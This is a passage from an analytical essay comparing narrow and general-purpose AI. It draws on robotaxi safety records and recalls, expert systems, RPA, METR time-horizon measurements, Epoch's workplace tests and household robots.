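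| What had people prepared? | Waypoints, speed limits and a course without traffic | A detailed map and a closed base without pedestrians or traffic lights |
| How many were in use? | 23 prototypes in the final, none in service | 11 prototypes in the final, none in service |
| Who took over when it failed? | Officials following behind, who could stop it by radio | The same officials, and teams that could reposition cars between missions |

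None of these cars had anything like general intelligence. Stanley could not have handled a junction, and Boss could do nothing but drive. The races therefore showed that engineers could break a task as complicated as driving into narrow parts and build a competent system from them. That supports the claim that narrow machines can do much of what people want, and extends it beyond fixed tracks. But the evidence covers only the setting DARPA specified, which *Street smarts for Boss*, a paper on the car's traffic rules, calls a "simplified urban environment".

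Ordinary street driving was further off than some people inferred from the races. DARPA fairly told Congress that the 2005 race had "demonstrate[d] conclusively" that vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds, and warned that safe driving in all environments was still a challenge. Four years after that race, Urmson and colleagues were bolder, writing that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous but "when and where can I get one?" More than a decade passed between the Urban Challenge and the first driverless taxi rides for the public, and the armed forces fell far short of making a third of their combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

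Urmson and colleagues, who built Boss, listed pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers and heavy traffic as remaining challenges, and added that nobody yet knew how to verify that such complex software was safe. They expected machine learning to help most, because the necessary models were too complicated to write by hand. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Campbell, How and Murray, also described long-term research challenges. Boss's builders found one of the first uses for their methods in mining trucks, which run on privately owned sites rather than public roads.

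The races gave little idea of how long the remaining work would take, because winning a race requires only one good run. Stanley's team measured the distance between failures serious enough for a human driver to intervene. It was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles by July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failures. By the same calculation used for automatic landings, that record is still compatible with one failure every 140 miles. A car that unreliable would finish a 132-mile course about 39% of the time, and so have a real chance of winning.

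Street driving requires far greater reliability. Montemerlo and colleagues put American road deaths at over 40,000 a year, and Americans were driving about 3 trillion miles a year, or roughly 75 million miles per death. That is more than 500,000 times the 132 miles driverless cars had managed, so going from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months had closed very little of the gap. The comparison is inexact because most failures of a driverless car would not kill anyone.

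## Robotaxis, 2009 to 2026

Google began a self-driving car project in 2009 and hired leading members of the teams that had built Stanley and Boss. By late 2010, less than two years after the project began, its cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes on California roads without a person taking over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, about ten years after the cars completed those routes, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

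### Why the streets took so long

Streets produce a huge variety of odd events, and each kind is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and a car encounters each of them about once in a million miles. After a million miles of testing, engineers would not have seen about 37% of them, and their cars would encounter an unfamiliar one every 2,700 miles. After three million miles, 5% would remain unseen, and the cars would encounter one every 20,000 miles. The problem is worse on real streets, because some events are far rarer than others and nobody has the full list.

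The races had also left out pedestrians and most of the need to predict what other people would do. On a city street, a woman standing at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a lift, and what she does depends partly on what the car does. If the car waits until it is certain what people will do, it will never get through a busy junction, but if it assumes they will give way, it will eventually hit someone. Junior's team had faced the same trade-off in 2007.

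Then there is the problem of proof. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal crashes at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule that applied to automatic landing, a driverless fleet would need roughly

3 / (1.25 per 100 million miles) = 240 million miles

without a fatal crash before that record alone showed it to be safer than human drivers. A hundred test cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would take 24 years. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with no one at the wheel only in February 2023, along with two collisions serious enough for a police report. Minor collisions supply evidence sooner because they are more common, but they are an uncertain guide to deaths.

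Software updates make the evidence harder to use, because some of the miles were driven by versions that no longer run. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let its cars pass stopped school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the recall covered versions from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. An update therefore probably introduced the fault after Waymo's cars had already driven tens of millions of miles.

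### Two accidents that set the industry back

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

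A human operator sat in the driver's seat to prevent this, but was looking at a phone. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Bainbridge had described this failure of human monitoring 35 years earlier.

The second accident involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The software wrongly registered a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car dragged the woman about 20 feet. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is sensible after most collisions.

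California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The department cited the danger and misleading information from Cruise. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

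### How a Waymo car drives

A Waymo car drives only inside a service area that the company has mapped in advance, down to kerbs, lane markings and traffic lights. The car finds its position by matching sensor readings to this map. The Jaguars that have carried most of Waymo's passengers have 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser light. Cameras read signs and colours but work poorly in glare, radar measures speed directly and works in fog, and lidar works in the dark. Because these sensors have different weaknesses, they are less likely to all miss the same object than several sensors of one type.

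The software then predicts several possible paths for each nearby road user over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. A cyclist approaching a parked van, for instance, will probably swerve around it. Next, the software chooses a path and speed for the car. In a much simplified form, it looks for the plan with the lowest

cost = chance of a collision × severity + delay

If a collision counts as 10,000 times as bad as losing a second, a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the cyclist is as bad as a 10-second delay, so the car should slow down if that takes less than 10 seconds. Real planners weigh many more dangers and learn much of the weighting from data.

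When the software can't resolve a question, such as whether a row of cones closes a lane, the car can ask remote staff. They answer or suggest a route, but the car still does the driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles, so one person can help many cars.

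### Half a million trips a week

By November 2026 Waymo was making more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Most of these trips were probably in California, where Hubbard counts 1,528,823 rides in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. On average, a ride therefore took nearly twice as much driving as the passenger's own trip. Some empty driving is unavoidable because the car has to reach its next passenger, but miles with no ride assigned also rose by 50% between the two quarters. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand and that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas.

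### The crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its percentages imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
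| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under federal rules. Researchers based the human figures on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

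Three serious crashes is a small number, but luck cannot explain most of the gap between 3 and 58. A fleet whose true average was nine over this distance would have only about a 2% chance of recording three or fewer, and nine is still less than a sixth of 58. The greatest improvement is at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. About half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which are harder for a car to prevent when it is the one hit from behind.

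Empty cars lower the injury figures because they have no passengers to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human ones. Someone was injured in 65.6% of the human crashes, 43.8% of the driverless crashes with a passenger in the car, and 13.8% of those with an empty car. Occupancy explained about 42% of the gap in severity between human and driverless crashes. If Waymo's crashes had all caused injuries at the rate Jang found for occupied cars, its 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%. This correction is rough, since the two datasets cover different periods and crashes.

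Other researchers have found large reductions. Jang cites a 2026 study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

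Waymo's cars therefore very likely injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kind of street. The comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether deaths alone are lower. It also covers only mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo drove employees and guests on freeways for more than a year before it offered freeway rides to paying passengers in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master," according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes millions of miles of testing on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

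On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped freeway rides the next day.

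In June it recalled the software on all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incursions to software that either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault is a weighting error, like setting the wrong severity in the formula above. A car can detect cones and still drive between them if its software gives more weight to another danger.

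Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight and made cars slow down if they might be in one. The company also took steps to identify planned closures beforehand and to give remote staff a larger role. All the vehicles had the update by 29 June. Public freeway rides returned a month later, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said the rides would cover its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

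On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

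The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways effective 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides elsewhere, although it continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for that. Waymo told the Associated Press that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

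### Rules that people change on the spot

A construction zone changes the rules of the road for a night or a week. The map is out of date, the painted lines may be wrong, and cones override both. Planned closures are easier to handle because Waymo can load their schedule into its cars. This is another way of preparing the surroundings, using data instead of fences. A police officer's decision to slow traffic isn't on any schedule, so the car has to work out what the patrol cars are doing.

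Other recalls follow a similar pattern. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software that could slow a vehicle for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In November NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether an earlier remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School buses are common, but the rules change for everyone near one while its stop arm is out.

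Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, and without a count of how often they do it on the same freeways, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars were worse. But seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake in one day, and unlike human drivers, they share software. The voting system on the Trident airliner protected passengers only if its three channels failed independently, and cars running the same program have very little of that independence.

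A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop and wait for remote staff, as a mine truck does, but at freeway speeds stopping in a lane is itself dangerous. The crash record did not reveal these problems in advance, because it uses surface streets as its benchmark and excludes incursions that hurt nobody.

The DMV had a simple remedy. It narrowed Waymo's permission by removing freeways from the operating domain, and half a million trips a week continued on other roads. This is an advantage of a system whose tasks and places people can list. The remedy worked because a regulator could see the failures and had the power to act, but it came only after Waymo's own fix had failed to prevent more failures.

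### What the car does and what people do

A Waymo car chooses its own route, lane and speed, and decides when to give way and when to go. It makes far more decisions than any mine truck or metro train, in surroundings that people have prepared much less. Waymo supplies the map, sets the limits of the service area, and provides cleaners, chargers and remote staff. California also requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and lets officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* explains.

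The service is well past demonstration, with thousands of cars on the road. When a car cannot continue, it stops, or pulls over if it can. Remote staff send it guidance, and as a last resort, someone drives out to retrieve it. Nobody can brake for it in an emergency, so the fallback depends heavily on the software detecting problems early.

### From separate modules to pretrained models

Early self-driving software was a chain of separate modules. One found objects, another predicted their movement, and a third chose a path, often with hand-written rules like those Boss used at junctions. Engineers could test each module alone, but each module passed on only what its designers had thought to include. If the first module's output was "pedestrian, 12 metres", the fact that the pedestrian was a police officer waving traffic through never reached the planner.

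Learned models gradually replaced the rules. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a neural network to imitate human driving from 30 million examples, or about 60 days of driving. Imitation alone was not enough, because good drivers rarely drift out of their lane and so rarely show how to recover. The researchers had to add artificial examples of drifting and collisions. The network was still a specialised model, trained only to drive.

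*EMMA*, a paper that Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo published in 2024, started instead from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The EMMA model receives camera images, a written instruction such as "turn right", and the car's recent positions as text. It then writes where the car should go next as pairs of numbers. For example, "5.0, 0.1" could mean five metres ahead and ten centimetres to the left. Having it describe the scene and important objects before giving the path improved its planning by 6.7%. Training one model on planning, object detection and road layout together improved all three.

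Gemini is attractive because it has already learned about fires, floods and hand signals from text and pictures unrelated to driving, whereas a fleet might need many millions of miles to collect enough examples of its own. But EMMA was a research model that could process only a few images at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

In December 2025 Waymo described a more practical design in a post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower one, adapted from Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, for example, the fast component may detect free space while the slower one signals that the car should go another way. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate layer checks before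 the car follows it. Waymo trains large versions of these models and uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

Tesla has gone further in merging the modules. The release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, describe a single neural network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla uses cameras without lidar. The British company Wayve also trains one network to drive directly from sensor data, without a detailed map, and its LINGO-2 model can describe its actions in words as it drives. Waymo's design keeps more intermediate results that engineers can inspect, but it requires more sensors and more mapping.

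### Is the car still narrow?

If narrowness means a restricted set of tasks and outputs, robotaxis are the most impressive narrow systems yet. The car's software controls steering, speed and signals. A passenger can't have it draft a letter, whatever its Gemini-derived component may have learned about writing one. Any direct harm it caused would still come through driving.

The other reading is that driving well eventually requires knowledge of nearly everything that might turn up on a street, and that developers have turned to general-purpose models to get it. The dates support only a weaker version of this. Specialised models were enough to start a driverless service, since Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles with no one at the wheel by late 2023, before it published EMMA. General-purpose models came later, mainly to help with unusual scenes. They have not solved that problem either, since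 the freeway incursions began four months after Waymo described its new design. Waymo has not published a comparison showing how much the broad pretraining contributes on the road.

The mixture matters for safety because the car is still narrow in what it can do but no longer as narrow in what its model has learned. Engineers can still list everything the car can do, but they can no longer list what its model has learned or draw a fault tree for how that model interprets an unfamiliar scene. A law that defined narrow AI by its outputs would cover this car, but one that defined it by its training data might not.

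## Work that waited for general-purpose models, 1980 to 2026

Robotaxis were carrying passengers before their makers gave them general-purpose models. Narrow systems achieved less autonomy in clerical work, customer service and housework. Companies tried to automate these jobs from 1980 onward, but usually the machine did the routine part and a person did the rest.

### XCON and its rules

In the late 1970s, customers ordered Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers as separate parts, such as a processor and disk drives. Technicians then worked out which cables and cabinets were missing and where each circuit board should go. When they got it wrong, the company often had to supply the missing parts for free.

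John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program to do this work, and Digital began using it in 1980. The program, first called R1 and later XCON, was an expert system, which stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. In plain English, one of its rules was roughly: if a disk drive with two connections has no controller, and two suitable controllers are free, connect the drive to both. XCON worked in a loop:

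1. Compare the conditions of the rules with the description of the order so far.
2. Choose a rule that matches, preferring a more specific one.
3. Carry out its action, such as adding a cable, which changes the description.
4. Repeat until the configuration is complete.

A typical order took about a thousand of these steps. By the late 1980s Digital estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year.

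XCON's rules needed constant work. The system began with about 750 rules and had about 3,300 by late 1983. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had 6,200 and that about half changed every year, or about 12 every working day. New products caused many of these changes. Each change was risky because every rule read and altered the same description of the order. A new rule could fire where its author did not expect it, or stop an old one from firing. Most of the roughly 19 million pairs of rules did not interfere with each other, but engineers could not easily tell which ones did.

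XCON was still a success, partly because Digital controlled the catalogue. The catalogue limited every order to known parts, much as floor markers give a warehouse robot known positions. Expert systems did worse when users could enter anything. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a skin-disease program that was given a description of a rusty old car and diagnosed measles. Engineers call this "brittleness", meaning that a program works well within its subject but fails absurdly just outside it, without detecting that it has left.

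Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project he started in 1984 to write down common sense. Its staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand, and by 2017 it had more than 24 million of them. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it could never take on a new office job from a description in ordinary English.

### Chatbots and click-replaying software

Customer-service chatbots of the 2010s had a similar weakness. Designers listed the requests they expected, such as "track my order", with several phrasings of each, and wrote a script for the software to follow when a customer's message matched one. A message like "the parcel came, but it's my neighbour's and I'm away until Friday" contains three familiar topics but matches no script. In 2015 Facebook introduced M, an assistant that would take almost any request. The software could not handle most of them, so staff did, and the company closed M in January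 2018.

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that replays a person's clicks and typing. It became popular because it let companies automate work in old programs without rewriting them. Suppose a company wants an RPA program to copy the amount from each supplier's invoice into its accounts.

1. The first supplier prints "Total" at the bottom of the page, so the program copies the number beside that word.
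2. Another supplier writes "Amount due". The program finds nothing, and someone adds the phrase to its list.
3. Another prints "Total" twice, before and after tax. The program copies the first number and the company underpays. Someone adds a rule to use the last "Total" on the page.
4. A German supplier writes 1.250,00 for twelve hundred and fifty euros, which the program reads as 1.25. Someone adds a rule about commas.
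5. The first supplier redesigns its invoice and ends it with "Total savings this year". The rule from step 3 now pays out the savings.
6. A supplier sends an invoice for six chairs with a note: "Two arrived broken, so just pay us for the others."

No layout rule will deal with the note. The other cases can be fixed, but often the fix is not worth the money. If writing and testing the rules for one supplier takes four hours, and the program saves two minutes per invoice, the company needs 120 invoices to recover the time. That would take ten years with a supplier that sends one invoice a month. It makes sense to automate invoices from the few suppliers who send most of them and leave the rest to a clerk.

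Figures from two consultancies are consistent with this. EY said in 2016 that it had seen 30–50% of initial robotic process automation (RPA) projects fail, and Deloitte found in 2017 that only 3% of the organisations it surveyed had reached 50 or more software robots. Both firms sold advice on RPA, so they had reason to stress how hard it was to do alone.

### One model, many tasks

The turning point was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. It had learned to predict the next piece of text by training on hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web. A user could give it the text of three invoices, each followed by the correct amount, and then a fourth invoice. The most likely continuation was the fourth amount, so GPT-3 would tend to write it. Nobody had to retrain the model or program a rule, and the same model would translate a sentence if the examples were translations.

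In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 answered 64% of a set of trivia questions correctly with only an instruction and 71% with a few dozen examples. Its skills were uneven. With examples, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only about a quarter of four-digit ones, which any pocket calculator can do. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of the model on human ratings of its answers, which made them much better at following a plain instruction without examples.

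The company with the invoices can now add a supplier in almost no time, instead of four hours. The instruction might be "find the amount payable, including tax, and tell me if anything in the message changes it". The model can still misread a number, so the company should keep a simple rule to check that the items and the tax add up to the total.

Later models also operate software themselves. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records, which is work that companies bought RPA to do. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. A model that reads the screen can look for a button that has moved, whereas an RPA program that replays fixed positions clicks where the button used to be. But on the screens its developers prepared it for, the RPA program works far faster and does the same thing every time.

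### How long a software task can models finish?

Programming is the kind of office work where general-purpose models have gone furthest alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same ones, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

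chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would take, and a model may finish it much faster.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them, and no expert system or RPA program came close to this level of performance.

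A 50% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. If s were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The value of s is invented, but on any realistic curve a model is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon. This matters less in programming than in landing an aircraft, because a programmer can run tests, discard a failed attempt and ask for another.

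The horizons are also uncertain. In its January 2026 task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

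Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early doublings therefore represented little progress, while the later ones represented more.

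### Tasks with checkable answers

METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks whose answers a program can check. These are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on by reinforcement learning, because the same program can supply the score. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

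METR tried some of those too. It asked models to design new tests of AI, which its staff then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, though METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that there were few tasks of this kind, so they give little idea of how fast models are improving at them.

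Figures from inside the AI companies show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. The writer Ramez Naam used data of this kind to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which Faisal gives as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

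Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because they compare real work with an extrapolation based on general test scores, not with METR's measurements of the same systems. Employees also sometimes ask for impossible things, which lowers the success rate of any worker, human or not. Naam raises both objections himself. Even if the true ratio were 10, a manager who planned around METR's chart would expect far more than the systems could deliver.

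### Epoch's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. It stressed that this was still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of their work.

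One of the failures shows how a small error can ruin a long task. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the blanks as a major finding about the models' abilities. The code ran correctly and no automatic check was in place to flag the error, so catching it would have required a researcher to suspect the setup.

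*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models. None reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

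No model passed, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A test will always show models failing if its tasks are removed once models master them. Such a test is better evidence of which parts of a job remain for people than of how much of the job models can do. Most of the remaining work at Epoch requires someone to judge whether a result is any good.

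### Doors, towels and dishes

Physical handling took even longer to automate. After its vehicle races, DARPA held a contest for robots that could work in a damaged building, with the final in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each of the 23 robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Operators out of sight guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. The winner, a South Korean robot called DRC-Hubo, finished in under 45 minutes. Only two others completed all eight tasks, and many robots fell over, some at the door.

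Lack of general intelligence was not the main problem, because the teams knew nearly all the tasks beforehand and people made many of the decisions. Unlike a self-driving car, which has to avoid contact, a robot hand has to touch things, and what happens next depends on their weight, friction and softness, which a camera can't measure directly.

The robot vacuum avoids nearly all of this. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and has since sold more than 50 million home robots. Early models had no map. They drove in spirals and straight lines, turned when they bumped into something, and eventually crossed most of the floor. This was good enough because a bump does no damage and the vacuum can clean a missed patch the next day.

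Folding laundry leaves less room for error. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot fold towels it had never handled. It succeeded in all 50 attempts but took an average of nearly 25 minutes per towel. The method depended on finding a towel's corners, so folding a shirt would have needed another program.

Newer robots use a general-purpose model adapted for movement. Developers take a model trained on pictures and text and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. The adapted model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and produces movements for the arms and wheels. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described such a model, π0.5, and tested it in homes outside its training data. Its performance improved as the company added more homes to the training data, and with about 100 it came close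 to that of a model trained in the test homes. In January 2026 another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without help, though one successful run gives little idea of how reliable the robot is.

OK-Robot, a 2024 project at New York University, combined general-purpose vision models with standard methods for moving and grasping. When asked to pick up a named object and put it somewhere else, it succeeded 58.5% of the time across ten unfamiliar homes. The rate rose to 82% after the researchers cleared away clutter, so performance still depended a good deal on preparing the surroundings.

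The other project, Robot Utility Models, trained a separate model on about 1,000 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bag. The models succeeded about 74% of the time in new places. The figure rose to 90% when a general-purpose model checked the robot's result and had it retry after a failure. That is high for one action, but a robot with a 90% chance of putting away each object would put away 20 without a failure only 12% of the time.

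Home robots still need human help with some chores. When the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, its $20,000 home humanoid, in October 2025, it said staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

### Did the work need generality, or only cheaper automation?

Many of the individual tasks did not need a general-purpose model. Specialised models trained on large collections of invoices can find the amount payable without a rule for each supplier. Governments have also changed the invoices themselves. Since January 2019 Italy has required most businesses to bill each other through a state system in a standard electronic format, with the amount always in the same field, so a very simple program can read it. The Berkeley robot folded towels and the New York models opened drawers without being able to do much else. For tasks like these, a general-purpose model mostly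 removes the cost of building another narrow system, which is why it can be used even for a supplier who sends one invoice a month.

The case that general-purpose models were needed is stronger for whole jobs than for single tasks. A company could in principle build a narrow system for every task a clerk does, but only if it could list those tasks. XCON's engineers had a catalogue to work from and still changed half their rules every year. Facebook M had no list of tasks, and people did most of its work.

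Narrow systems stalled on jobs where inputs vary without limit, people state the goal in ordinary language, and nobody can prepare the surroundings.

| Task | Inputs | Goal | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing an airliner | A few measurements | A set path | Radio beams, clear runway |
| Configuring a VAX | Parts from one catalogue | A complete computer | Controlled by Digital |
| City driving | Almost anything on a road | An address | Mapped, but other people change them |
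| Paying invoices | Any layout or wording | Partly in notes and emails | Controlled by suppliers |
| Writing software | Any program or request | In prose, often incomplete | Code that other people edit |
| Tidying a kitchen | Any household object | In speech | A home the maker has never seen |

City driving has the first feature and some of the third, but a passenger's goal is only an address. This may be why narrow systems got so far with it and then had trouble with construction zones, where people had changed the surroundings overnight. The robot vacuum is a different kind of exception. It works in homes that nobody has prepared beyond picking up a few cables, because its mistakes do little harm and a partly clean floor is still useful.

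Money and organisation can often remove two of these features. A standard form limits the inputs, and a fence or a cleared floor prepares the surroundings. Goals stated in language are harder to remove, as the history of programming shows. In the 1950s "automatic programming" meant compilers, narrow programs that translate formulas and commands into processor instructions. They did this well, replacing work programmers had done by hand, because every valid input followed a fixed grammar. Programmers still had to turn what a customer wanted into that grammar, and stating those wishes precisely enough for a narrow system would already have been most of that job.

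## Specialised against general-purpose models, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. For several years afterwards, many of the most striking results in AI came from specialised models like it. General-purpose models have since become good enough to take the same tests, so researchers can compare the two directly.

Comparing specialised and general-purpose models helps test whether narrow systems can supply most of the benefit people want from AI. General-purpose models are already used for office work that narrow systems could not do. If they also outperform narrow systems at the tasks those systems do well, relying only on narrow systems means giving up performance as well as range.

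### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

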